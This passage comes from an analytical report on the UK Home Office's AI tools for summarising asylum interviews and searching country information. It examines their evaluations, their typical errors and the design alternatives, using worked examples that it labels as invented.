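The source of the 23-minute saving is also unclear. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. The Open Rights Group's lawyers doubt that an official who checked a summary against the whole transcript would save any time. But people read faster when they already know what a text is about, and officials in the pilot said that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim. Some may have read the transcript once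 instead of twice. The Home Office reported how much time officials saved but not which pages they read, so its results fit either explanation.

The percentages from the user survey are weaker evidence than they appear because few officials replied. After the first period, 26 of the 60 officials (43 per cent) replied. After the second, only 6 of 45 (13 per cent) did, and the Home Office left out their answers. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

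| Answer from the first survey | Share | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would continue to use the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the information | 23% | 6 |

Campaigners often quote the last figure as a share of all caseworkers, but it represents six people. Another 34 users did not reply, so the share of all 60 users who lacked full confidence could be anywhere from 10 to 67 per cent.

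Some officials complained in interviews that the summary saved them little time because it did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had deliberately left references out to make the pilot technically simpler, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. To add references, the software would also have to number the answers, the model would have to attach the right number to each statement, and something would have to check the result, because a model can generate a wrong reference as easily as a wrong date. It is unclear whether the current version has references. Illingworth writes that officials cannot trace an error to its source, but his evidence comes from the pilot.

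### Checks since April 2026

Specialists no longer check every summary. On 20 April 2026, Norris told an MP who had asked about error rates that specialists had reviewed all the summaries in the pilot. A week later, ACS became operational and Norris told Parliament that the arrangements for evaluating it were still "being set out". In another answer published the next day, he described the tool as not yet fully operational, so some officials may have received it before others.

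Illingworth reports, from replies to freedom of information requests, that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 have no reported result. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, puts the share checked at 0.3 per cent of the summaries that ACS generated between April and July. That figure is probably an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed the total. Illingworth gets about the same result by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the Home Office handles each month. Even if the tool had produced only a tenth as many, specialists would have checked only about 3 per cent of them, so a summary of the kind they removed in the pilot will now normally reach the official.

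The 45 failures are 22 per cent of the sample, well above the pilot's 9 per cent. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent, but the Home Office may have chosen the summaries another way. Specialists also sent 56 failed or flagged summaries to a second review, and 26 did not fail it, so some of the first verdicts may have been too harsh.

The two rates also measure different things. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the current rules, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a bad score for this. A summary that left out most of the claim would presumably fail as useless, but one that described the claim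 well and omitted a rape that the applicant mentioned once could pass. The current test is more lenient about omissions, yet more summaries fail it. Specialists may be strict about usefulness, or the tool may work less well on the full range of cases than it did in two units.

Officials can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even at a tenth of the failure rate specialists found, there would have been far more than seven bad summaries to report. Either officials did not notice them or, as Illingworth suggests of any voluntary channel, they did not bother to report them.

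The Home Office has promised to publish newer evaluations of its AI tools. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, relaying a report in The Guardian, mentions this plan. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told WIRED that the ministry had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations". The evaluations were still unpublished when the spokesperson said this on 27 October 2026. The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office, has asked the Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while drawing up next year's inspections.

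### How a summary goes wrong

Researchers call a summary faithful if everything in it follows from the source. The Home Office's consistency score seems to measure something close to this. The most obvious failure is adding something the source doesn't support, even a small detail. For example, an applicant might say that men in uniform came to the house, and the model might write that the police came, because "police" is a likely word in such a sentence. If the men belonged to a militia, the summary has changed who the persecutor is, which bears on whether the applicant could have asked the state for protection.

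An accurate summary can still leave out important details. To reduce 50 pages to one or two, a model must omit nearly everything, and the Open Rights Group's lawyers point out that it may not select the details a person would consider relevant. In an asylum claim, which details are relevant may also change after the interview. For example, a passing remark about an uncle's political party becomes important when a later country report describes arrests of party members' relatives. A summary generated before the official has read that report cannot be relied on to include the remark.

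Where a statement comes in the interview can also matter. The lawyers cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that language models can concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text and struggle with the middle. If an interview opens with questions about identity and family and closes with formalities, the account of persecution falls in the middle.

Models also tend to remove uncertainty and ambiguity from what a speaker said. Words such as "maybe" and "I think" show how sure a witness is, but they are easy to cut when shortening a text. "They took my brother" could describe an arrest, a kidnapping or forced recruitment, and if the summary uses "arrested", the official can't see that the original was ambiguous. Models can also miss meaning that is only implied. A man who fears persecution for being gay may talk about "my friend" throughout the interview and expect the listener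 to understand. The lawyers cite research, done with short-story writers, in which language models struggled with this kind of subtext in the writers' own stories.

If an applicant calls a cousin "brother", as people in many families do, the summary may list one more brother than he gave at screening. The lawyers attribute such cultural mistakes to training data that comes mostly from English-language texts. Johari, a law lecturer in India, adds that a generative model writes coherent prose whether or not its source is coherent, which is especially dangerous with testimony that trauma has fragmented and an interpreter has translated. He regards the pilot's 9 per cent error rate as inherent in using a general-purpose model on such testimony. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because the Home Office never said what the errors were, and a better model or prompt might remove many of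 them. His point about coherence is stronger, because an official who reads a tidy summary first may find the applicant's own halting account less convincing.

The studies that the lawyers cite date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. This matters less for ACS, because GPT-4o also dates from 2024. Newer systems may improve unevenly. When Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he found that they no longer made the errors but still omitted information. His test was informal, and answering a health question is easier than condensing a long interview. But if summaries improve in the same way, the tool will still leave things out, and officials will see fewer mistakes that might make them suspicious.

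### Three days, maybe four

A summary can create a contradiction. Suppose a militia locks a man in a cellar and later lets him go. In answer 47 of his asylum interview he says, "Three days, maybe four, I could not see daylight." The summary reads, "The applicant was detained for four days."

Months later, the applicant states in writing that he was detained for three days. An official who compares this statement with the summary, which gives four days, may write that the account is internally inconsistent. The transcript contains no such inconsistency, because his first answer was three days and he said as he gave it that he was unsure.

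The omitted half of the sentence matters even more than the omitted "maybe". He said he could not count the days because he could not see daylight, which is an innocent explanation for any later difference in the number he gives. It also adds detail to his account and describes how the militia treated him. Without that explanation or the "maybe", the summary leaves a definite number that could be used against him.

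The specialists' consistency check might miss this because, as with DS's dates, the summary gives a figure that the man did mention. The sentence can also mislead in the applicant's favour, because "The applicant was detained" presents as fact a claim that the official still has to assess.

A more careful summary might read, "He says he was detained for 'three days, maybe four' and could not see daylight (answer 47)." This version is about ten words longer. Treating every answer this way would make the summary very long, so the tool's designers would have to decide where exact wording matters most. Dates, durations, numbers and the identity of the persecutors are good candidates, because officials commonly compare them across statements.

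### An index instead of a summary

The Open Rights Group's lawyers ask why the Home Office needs a summary at all. They suggest a tool that indexes or labels the transcript, with entries such as one listing the paragraphs that "contain the references to the applicant being tortured due to his sexuality". For the man in the cellar, an entry might read "Length of detention: answers 47 and 110". The entry gives no number of days, so it cannot mislead anyone about it. The official has to open the answers to learn how long the detention was, and there sees that the man said "maybe".

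An index of the interview transcript can still leave things out. A word search for "torture" will miss an applicant who says only "they attached the wires to my feet". A language model that reads and labels each answer would probably recognise this as torture, but it will overlook other things, and an official who opens only the listed answers will never find them. As a partial remedy, the designers can require the tool to put every answer under at least one heading, with a heading for answers that fit nowhere else. Ordinary software can then confirm that every answer appears in the index, though not that each is under the right heading. Even this limited check is impossible with a free-form summary, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the transcript.

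The headings also need careful wording. The lawyers' own example, "Tortured due to his sexuality", is too strong because it states that the ill-treatment happened, that it was serious enough to be torture and that his sexuality was the reason. The official has yet to decide any of this. Separate headings for "ill-treatment" and "sexual orientation" would lead to the same paragraphs without prejudging those questions.

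With neutral headings, an index comes out well ahead of a free summary on the three conditions for a provisional output.

| Condition | Free summary without references | Index with neutral headings |
|---|---|---|
| It points to identifiable source material | No, it refers only to the transcript as a whole | Yes, to numbered answers |
| The official can discard it without leaving a gap in the reasons | Only if the official took every fact from the transcript | Yes, because it contains no facts about the claim |
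| It has no weight as evidence or as a finding | Not if the official relies on its wording, as with "four days" | Yes, although a missing entry can still affect what the official reads |

A summary with a reference for each statement falls between the two. It meets the first condition and makes the second easier to meet, because the official can go straight to the answer and cite it. However, the references do not show what the model left out.

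A summary explains what a claim is about better than an index does. An official who opens an unfamiliar file and sees forty headings has to work out the story alone, and 20 of the 26 officials surveyed said the summary helped with this. A short paragraph above an index could keep much of that benefit. It could state who the applicant fears and why, mark this as the applicant's claim, and leave dates and details to the transcript.

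Training materials already encourage immigration judges to use Microsoft's Copilot to index and summarise the parties' evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The Home Office compared ACS with unaided reading, so it is unknown how many of the 23 minutes an index would also have saved asylum officials. A new pilot could find out by giving one group of officials an index and another a summary with references, and recording what each group missed.

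## Searching and summarising country information

An asylum official also has to learn about the country the applicant left, and the answer to one question may be spread over several documents written years apart. The second Home Office tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), searches these documents and writes an answer. Every decision-making unit has had APS since July 2025, nine months longer than it has had ACS.

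### From a query to a generated answer

Tools like these typically use retrieval-augmented generation, which combines a language model with a search of stored documents. *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI* (Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a technical report for the Austrian Red Cross, describes the main parts of this technique.

First, software splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. Short passages allow a more precise comparison with the query, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a paragraph from its heading, such as "Situation before August 2021".

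Next, the software ranks the passages. It converts each passage and the user's query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then compares the query's list with each passage's list, commonly by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score measures similarity of subject and wording, not truth or age, so two passages that contradict each other ("the police protect converts", "the police do not protect converts") may both score highly.

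The software then puts the highest-ranked passages into a prompt, along with the query and an instruction to answer from those passages. If twelve passages are relevant to the question and the software supplies only five, the other seven cannot affect the answer, however good the model is. The model may also overlook passages in the middle of a long prompt, as it may overlook the middle of a transcript.

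Finally, the tool attaches references. In one common design, the model generates a passage number after each sentence, which the software turns into a link. The link may work but lead to a passage that does not support the sentence.

ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), from the Austrian Red Cross's country information unit, says that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. It also warns against relying on the setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next word, because this makes the output more consistent but not more accurate.

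The Home Office has published little about how APS carries out these steps. Officials type queries into a chat interface, and the tool finds and summarises two kinds of Home Office document, country policy and information notes and the replies to officials' individual research requests. Norris mentioned only the notes when he described the tool to Parliament in April 2026. Alsherif and Deen name GPT-4o as the model. The answers include references, which officials in the pilot were asked to rate. The Open Rights Group's lawyers wrongly assumed that APS, like the pilot version of ACS, gave no references. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also mistakenly attributes to APS a complaint that the Home Office recorded about ACS.

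The Home Office has not disclosed how APS splits and ranks documents, how many passages reach the model, whether newer documents take priority, or whether a reference leads to a paragraph or to the front page of a long note. It says officials cannot decide a claim from APS alone and need to open the full document. The lawyers reply that a system can make officials open a document but cannot ensure they consider it.

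### Thirty-seven minutes a case

The Home Office tested APS in two units between October and December 2024. Fifty officials used it and 30 worked without it. Together they logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. Those who had APS spent on average 37 minutes less per case on country research, about 12 minutes less before the interview and 25 less while writing the decision.

The Home Office did not publish the total research time, so the percentage saved is unknown. It checked that the two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but did not report how experienced the officials were. The Home Office says new officials find country research especially slow, so if the comparison group had more of them, part of the saving came from the difference in experience. The officials again recorded their own times.

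Users reported that APS gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of queries. Of the 50 users, 39 replied to the follow-up survey, a far better response than ACS received. Of these, 31 were confident that the answers accurately represented the country notes, two were not, and six took neither position (figures converted from percentages). Only 21 (54 per cent) wanted to keep using the tool. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly, and many wanted it to cover more sources, although the Home Office had deliberately limited its functions to discourage over-reliance.

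None of these figures measures accuracy. An official has to open the link to see that a sentence contradicts the linked paragraph, and has to know the note already or read it to notice that a paragraph is missing. Someone who uses APS to avoid reading the note therefore can't easily judge its answers. A fluent answer with a reference after every sentence would inspire confidence even if it left out the best evidence. The survey also measured confidence only once, at the end, so it gives no error rate per answer.

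In a proper test, country researchers would take a set of realistic queries and mark every passage relevant to each one, without seeing the tool's answers. They would then count how many of those passages the tool found and how many of its sentences were supported by the references it gave. An answer could have references that support every sentence even though the tool found only 40 per cent of the relevant passages. The Home Office may have done something like this, since Norris told Parliament that experts continue to test APS with its country information team, but it has published no results.

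The Home Office compared the quality of decisions by having reviewers check a sample from each group. They approved similar proportions of the decisions, and the Home Office concluded that APS had not affected quality. It did not publish the sample size, and the standard was low to begin with. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that only 51 per cent of the adult asylum decisions sampled between April 2024 and March 2025 were satisfactory. A tool could leave that figure unchanged and still introduce new errors into decisions that would have failed anyway.

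Outsiders are unlikely to see more of the evaluation of the asylum pilots. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could refuse a request for further information about it. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records that the Commissioner accepted two exemptions, one for the formulation of government policy and one for information provided in confidence.

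### After the rollout

Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the effectiveness and reliability of APS varied once every unit had it, but he gives no measurements. Uptake was also uneven. His inspectors surveyed decision-makers in a survey that closed in August 2025. Of the 252 who answered the question on AI use, 95 had used APS and 142 had not used any AI tool. Managers blamed low awareness on the simultaneous rollout of Microsoft's Copilot.

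In the same survey, 72 officials agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. These answers are weak evidence about APS, partly because the question covered every AI tool and partly because 138 people answered it when only 110 said they had used one. Fifty-five agreed that the tools had helped productivity and 38 disagreed, a less positive result than one would expect from a saving of 37 minutes a case.

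Thirty-eight officials had used other AI tools. Inspectors found evidence that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. Tuckett does not describe the text involved, so it is unclear whether any letter cited an unsuitable or non-existent country source.

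A general chatbot is riskier than APS for this work because it may draw on its training data or on whatever a web search returns, leaving the official no fixed set of documents to check. ACCORD similarly argues that comparing an AI output with material already collected is easier than verifying information of unknown origin. The small library that pilot users disliked is a safeguard in this respect.

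### Five standards for country information

Country researchers expect information to be relevant to the question, reliable, current, balanced and traceable to its source. An AI-generated answer can fall short on all five standards even if none of it is made up. ACCORD's requirements for AI tools include accuracy, up-to-date information, traceability, and human checking in proportion to the risk.

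Any search that ranks passages by similarity to the query can return outdated ones, because a 2019 passage about women in Kabul may match a query on that subject as well as a 2026 passage does. If the generated sentence is in the present tense and omits the date, the official has no warning that the information is old. People make this mistake too, as the official in DS's case did with the 2018 ruling on Kabul. Designers can make a tool show the date of every passage and favour newer ones, but favouring newer passages is a crude rule, because a recent note may repeat old evidence and a claim about events in 2015 needs evidence about 2015.

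A search can return passages that resemble the query but concern a different group. A query about converts to Christianity, for example, may return passages about people born into Christian families, whom the same government may treat differently. *Automating the Hostile Environment* raises a related concern that reliance on a narrow set of sources will disadvantage applicants with uncommon cases.

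To judge whether a statement is reliable, a reader needs to know who made it and how they knew. The model can easily drop this attribution when it shortens the text. A summary that says "Reports indicate that the police investigate attacks" could be based on a UN monitoring mission or on the police ministry's own website.

Summaries tend to omit disagreement between sources. If one organisation counted 30 arrests and another counted four, a summary may give only one figure or replace both with "some arrests", which is true but too vague to be useful. The disagreement is itself evidence, since it may mean that only one of the organisations has access to the prisons.

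Answers are hard to trace to their original sources because country notes already summarise other people's reports. Open Rights Group calls APS's answers "summaries of summaries". When an answer cites a paragraph of a Home Office note, the official must still follow the note's footnote to reach the original witness, survey or news report. The notes also contain the Home Office's general assessment of risk alongside the evidence for it. Once a model has reworded both, the official may mistake the Home Office's assessment for an independent report.

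A search that finds nothing is perhaps the most dangerous case. Suppose an applicant fears a local militia and APS finds no mention of attacks in her district. Researchers may have looked and found no attacks, nobody may have looked, the militia may have kept observers out, or APS may have ranked the relevant passage too low. "There is no evidence of attacks in the district" could describe any of these situations, but in a decision letter it implies that researchers looked and found none. A more accurate output would be "The documents searched do not mention this district", followed by a list of the documents and their dates.

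### One query in two wordings

An official can bring in bias simply by the way he or she phrases a query. Suppose an applicant is a journalist and the library contains four passages on journalists in his country, all invented for this example:

- a Home Office assessment from 2022, which concludes that journalists can generally work in the capital without serious harm
- a human rights group's report that police detained 30 journalists after an election in March 2025 and beat several of them
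- a press union's count of four detentions in the same month
- a 2025 reply to a research request, stating that researchers found no information about journalists in the northern provinces

The official could ask "Is it safe for journalists?" or "What evidence is there for and against risk to journalists, with dates?" The results below are plausible, but a real tool might produce different ones.

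| | "Is it safe for journalists?" | "What evidence is there for and against risk to journalists, with dates?" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage likely to dominate | The 2022 assessment, which answers the question almost in its own terms | The two 2025 counts of detentions |
| Possible answer | Journalists can generally work safely, although there have been some arrests. | A human rights group reported 30 detentions and several beatings in March 2025. A press union counted four detentions. A 2022 Home Office assessment found no general risk in the capital. Researchers found no information on the north. |
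| Possible sentence in the decision | Country information shows that journalists are generally safe. | I prefer the press union's figure because … |

The wording of the question affects both the ranking of passages and what the model writes from those it receives. Asking whether somewhere is safe invites a verdict, so the model may give one even if all four passages are in the prompt.

That verdict also addresses the wrong legal question. A one-in-ten chance of persecution is enough at stage two of the British test, and a country could be "generally safe" for journalists even if one in ten faced persecution. If 300 journalists work in this country, the human rights group's figure means that police detained 10 per cent of them, and the press union's figure means about 1 per cent. Detention is not always persecution, and an outspoken critic faces more danger than a sports reporter, but the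 choice between the two counts could still decide the claim. The first answer hides that choice. With the second, the official has to say which count they prefer, and the applicant's lawyer can challenge that preference.

The longer wording does not guarantee balance, because a model asked for evidence on both sides may pad out the weaker one. An official who has already decided to refuse can also ask for "evidence that journalists are safe" and receive only that. ACCORD warns against this practice with or without AI, insisting that research should be independent of the decision and not serve a predetermined outcome. Designers could reduce the problem by making the tool search for evidence on both sides whatever the user types, and by displaying the original passages, with source and date, above any generated text.

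For many queries, the retrieved passages would be enough without a generated answer. A dated list of passages easily meets the three conditions for a provisional output, and it gives the applicant something specific to respond to if the official has to disclose adverse country information. A generated answer can also meet the conditions if the official reads the passages and cites them, but a phrase from it such as "generally safe" is no longer provisional once the official copies it into the decision letter.

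### Research tools in other countries

Austria has started with the use of AI by researchers rather than decision-makers. The Austrian asylum office's country information unit and ACCORD run a joint project, ACUTE, to set standards for AI in country research. They plan a handbook and training, and will build or select a prototype only if it appears useful and feasible. Country information units from Germany, France, Norway, Sweden and several other countries take part, as does the Home Office team that writes the British notes.

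ACUTE covers finding and processing information, including translating local sources and transcribing audio. It excludes tools for preparing interviews, making decisions or drafting legal arguments. A specialist who uses AI to find a radio report in a local language can check the translation and the broadcaster before the report enters a published note, and every official who later uses the note benefits from that check. APS shows generated text after this stage, to an official with a quota of decisions to write. The Austrian arrangement is slower and doesn't help officials find the right paragraph in a long note, a real difficulty that APS was built to solve.

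UNHCR is more optimistic about the technology. Its paper *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research* describes "immense potential" in using AI to search large datasets, cross-reference information and find patterns. It, too, mainly argues for giving the tools to researchers.

In *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?*, Liontou describes the EU asylum agency's early warning system, which uses data about countries of origin to monitor conditions abroad and forecast how many people will apply for asylum. Her survey of European tools includes no tool at the agency that answers officials' questions about a country. The agency also records what national authorities are doing, and one entry (EUAA, 2026) covers a pilot of AI tools at Norway's Immigration Appeals Board. The Board says that it does not use AI to support decision-makers in assessing a case. The Home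 Office, by contrast, describes APS as providing "the policy basis for decisions".

Britain's chief inspector already has a statutory remit to review the content of the country information the Home Office compiles, and an independent advisory group helps with this. Alsherif and Deen want that group to examine AI summaries as well. Reviewers can read a published note at any time, but APS generates a new answer for each query, so the Home Office would have to keep the queries, retrieved passages and answers for the group to review.

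## Suggested questions and flagged inconsistencies

Officials check an applicant's account for internal consistency as well as against country information. By the time of the decision, the file may contain a screening record, one or two interview transcripts, a written statement and several documents. Software could compare these, flag passages that appear to differ, and suggest a question that lets the applicant explain. No public record shows any asylum authority using such a system. The Home Office has not said that ACS or APS does this, though some of the officials Tuckett found misusing chatbots in interviews may have tried it informally.

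### Comparing one applicant with another

The nearest documented tool, Asylum Text Analytics, looks for similarities between different people's applications. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security listed it among the tools of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency that decides asylum applications. According to the department's description, quoted by the advocacy organisation Refugees International, the tool scans the narrative sections of application forms for "common language patterns" to identify "plagiarism-based fraud". *Asylum Text Analytics (ATA)*, from ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technology staff, contains the same description.

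Little else is public. Refugees International found one privacy assessment of the underlying software and noticed that the department had been inconsistent about including the tool in its public lists. *USCIS Pressed To Unveil How It Uses AI In Asylum Cases* (Eakin, 2024) reported that the organisation sued for more records in December 2024. Alma, an immigration services company, describes a "Sentence Similarity Model" in the department's inventory that highlights similar language for asylum officers and makes no determination itself. This may be the same tool under a new name.

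Two honest applications can share wording because the same lawyer, interpreter or volunteer helped with both, or because the applicants survived the same raid. The Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) published questions from Congress about how the tool handles narratives by people whose first language is not English. These applicants may rely more on a helper's stock phrases.

A match could still be a provisional output if the officer saw both texts and then asked the applicant how they had prepared theirs. But the officer may be unable to show the applicant another person's confidential application, which makes the match hard to answer. The consequences can also be severe. Frankel (2026) writes that USCIS uses AI tools to increase the number of asylum applications it labels frivolous, a label that makes applicants lose other rights besides asylum. The department describes only the search for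 patterns, so it is unclear how an officer gets from a match to that label.

### From two passages to one question

A tool that compared one applicant's statements would first split each record into separate statements. It would store the source of each statement, including the document, answer number and date, and note whether an interpreter was present.

The tool would have to work out which statements concern the same event. "When they took me" may refer to the arrest in the screening record or to another two years later. If the tool merged the two arrests, it would flag a contradiction in almost every detail.

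This step also keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A file with 100 statements contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950, possible pairs, and most of these pair unrelated statements. A tool that compared them all and wrongly flagged 1 per cent would produce about 50 false flags. Comparing only statements about the same detail of the same event might leave 40 pairs.

Ordinary software can compare dates, durations and amounts. It can store "three days, maybe four" as a range, so that a later "three days" is not flagged. Free text is harder to compare. A language model could label each pair of statements as compatible, contradictory or unrelated, but the family terms that confuse summaries could also cause false flags.

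Finally, the tool would turn the difference into a question. A fixed template is safer than letting the model choose the words, because the model might produce a loaded question. The template could quote both passages, give the source of each and invite the applicant to explain.

Even a perfect comparison would depend on how accurate and complete the records are. UNHCR staff observed 32 British screening interviews in 2021, then audited the records of those cases and 50 randomly selected files. The Herald quotes their conclusion that registration and screening records were "often incomplete, inaccurate, or unreliable", and reports that officials routinely left central parts of the screening interview to interpreters. If an official typed only half an answer at screening and the applicant gives the whole answer later, a tool may flag the difference as an inconsistency in the applicant's account,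 even though the official caused it.

### An arrest in two calendars

Selam is an invented applicant from Ethiopia. She says that police in Addis Ababa arrested her because she is Tigrayan, shortly after war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020.

At screening, she gives the date of her arrest as 12 Hidar 2013. Hidar is the third month of the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian calendar. The interpreter passes on the day, month and year as numbers, and the official types "12/03/2013". Months later, a different interpreter converts the date correctly, and answer 38 of the interview transcript records the same day as "21 November 2020".

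An official who reads the first entry as 12 March 2013, without converting the date, will see two apparent reasons to disbelieve the applicant. There will seem to be a gap of more than seven years, and the earlier date will seem to conflict with country information, because in 2013 the war had not begun and a Tigrayan party was powerful in the national government.

A tool could present the difference in at least three ways.

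| Output | What it does | Provisional? |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant is inconsistent about her arrest." | Turns a difference between records into a conclusion about Selam, without naming a passage | No. It is a finding, and a refusal that repeated it would depend on it. |
| "These two passages differ: screening record, question 4.1, '12/03/2013'; interview, answer 38, '21 November 2020'." | Sends the official to both entries and leaves the cause open | Yes, if the official gives the flag itself no weight |
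| "The screening record gives 12/03/2013 for your arrest, and the interview record gives 21 November 2020. Please help me understand these dates." | Lets Selam explain | Yes. Her answer is evidence, but the question is not. |

The two passages write the same date differently, so "These two passages appear to differ" would be more accurate than "These two passages differ", though an official in a hurry may not notice the extra word. The open question works because it includes both entries. If the official asked only "When were you arrested?", Selam would probably repeat the November date, leaving the entry in the screening record unexplained.

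The tool could also check whether the two dates match when one is converted from another calendar used in the applicant's country. Here they match to the day, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The tool should show the official this conversion and keep both original entries visible, because if it hid them, the next reader of the file would have to discover the same problem.

Asking "Did you use the Ethiopian calendar?" would give Selam an explanation she could accept whether or not it was true. The official can ask her the open question first and then "Which calendar were you using?" A leading question would do little harm here, because anyone can check the conversion without relying on her reply, but it would matter more if the converted dates were three weeks apart.

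If Selam replies that she said "Hidar" and the interpreter gave only numbers, the official can write that both records give the same date once converted. The official can cite the two entries and her explanation as complete reasons, without relying on the flag.

### Why most flags could be wrong

As with dialect mismatches, most of a comparison tool's flags can be false even if it classifies individual pairs quite well. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that it compares 40 pairs of statements in a file, 2 of which contradict each other. It detects 90 per cent of contradictions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compatible pairs.

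| | Pairs | Share the tool flags | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contradictions | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Compatible statements | 38 | 10% | 3.8 |
| Total | 40 | | 5.6 |

Only about 32 per cent of the expected flags are correct (1.8 of 5.6). Yet the tool classifies 90 per cent of all pairs correctly, so its seller could truthfully advertise it as 90 per cent accurate.

An applicant whose 40 pairs were all compatible could expect four false flags. If the tool's errors were independent, the chance of such a file having no flags would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The official could therefore infer almost nothing from the mere presence of flags.

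If the false alarm rate were reduced to 1 per cent, the 38 compatible pairs would produce 0.38 false flags on average. About 83 per cent of all flags would then be correct, provided the tool still detected 90 per cent of real contradictions. But a stricter threshold usually means the tool misses more contradictions, so an official could not treat a file without flags as consistent.

If each flag shows the two passages that appear to conflict, the official can dismiss many false flags in a minute. The official may put the remaining false flags to the applicant as questions, and an applicant who has to defend four compatible statements in a row may become confused or stop volunteering information.

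### Why truthful people contradict themselves

In this calculation, a correct flag means that two statements really conflict, not that the applicant lied. The repeated interviews with refugees that Kinchin and Mougouei describe come from *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), by Herlihy, Scragg and Turner. They asked 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in Britain to describe one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, and later asked about the same events again. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had little to gain from inventing a story.

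Among participants with high levels of post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies rose with the time between interviews. A slow asylum procedure may therefore create some of the contradictions that officials later rely on.

In *Refugee Status Determinations and the Limits of Memory* (2010), Hilary Evans Cameron reviewed psychological research and concluded that decision-makers expect too much of memory, including memory for dates, durations and how often something happened. Software can compare these details most easily, so a tool built around them would readily find differences that, her review suggests, are the least useful for judging truthfulness.

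Graham, Herlihy and Brewin (2014), in *Overgeneral memory in asylum seekers and refugees*, found that participants with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression recalled fewer specific events when prompted. Such a person may give a general description at screening ("they used to beat us") and describe a particular incident later. A comparison tool might flag the incident as an addition to the story.

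People may also withhold something at first because they cannot yet say it to a stranger. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a charity for survivors of torture and trafficking, published a briefing on interviews with 18 British doctors, lawyers and psychologists about what prevents asylum seekers from disclosing sensitive information. For *The challenges faced during home office interview when seeking asylum*, Chaffelson, Smith and colleagues interviewed eight people who had been through the process. Both studies describe experiences of disclosure but do not measure how often people disclose late.

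A contradiction is evidence of lying only to the extent that liars contradict themselves more often than truthful people do. Suppose that 60 per cent of truthful applicants and 75 per cent of untruthful ones contradict themselves at least once. An official who initially thought an applicant equally likely to be truthful or untruthful should, after finding a contradiction, lower the estimated chance of truthfulness only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75)). Nobody knows the real percentages. Herlihy and her colleagues did not study people known to be lying, and someone who has memorised a false story may be more consistent than someone remembering a real event.

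Contradictions can still be useful evidence. In one Upper Tribunal case, the appellant first said that "the Taliban came to our house and took my brother away", but later said that the brother had died fighting the Taliban and that their parents had since revealed the truth. The judge did not accept this explanation, or that language difficulties or the limits of the first contact accounted for the change, and considered the inconsistency central to the claim. A comparison tool ought to find such a difference, but the judge reached a conclusion about it only after considering the appellant's explanation.

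### The duty to ask

Home Office interviewers must give applicants a chance to explain contradictions in their answers, significant differences from their screening or written statements, and anything that appears inconsistent with country reports. According to *Asylum interviews*, a refusal based on a contradiction that nobody raised with the applicant carries "a real risk that the decision will be flawed". Officials also cannot reject an account for lack of detail if they did not ask for it.

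The same principle applies to the Home Office on appeal. In a guide for lawyers, Pickup and Nollet quote a tribunal's warning that it may be very difficult to decide against an appellant who had no chance to address the Home Office's concern.

Officials often fail to ask applicants about credibility issues. UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026) reports an audit from late 2024 and early 2025, in which UNHCR staff observed interviews, reviewed files and spoke to officials. According to its summary, reproduced in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*, 27 of 60 interviews ended with credibility issues unresolved. The Home Office decided 17 of those 27 claims without another interview. It refused some applicants on credibility grounds that nobody had raised with them.

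The best argument for a comparison tool is that it can alert the official to a difference before the interview or during a break, so the applicant can explain it at the interview. The Home Office already allows interviewers to pause to look back over the account. If the official learns of the difference only after the interview, they have to write to the applicant or arrange another meeting, and may be tempted to do neither.

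The wording needs as much care as the timing. *Asylum interviews* tells officials not to ask questions that imply scepticism about the danger. For an applicant who delayed leaving the country, one of its example questions is "Can you tell me about what was happening during this period?" An official who asked "If you were really in danger, why did you wait six months?" would make the applicant defend a decision that the official has already judged.

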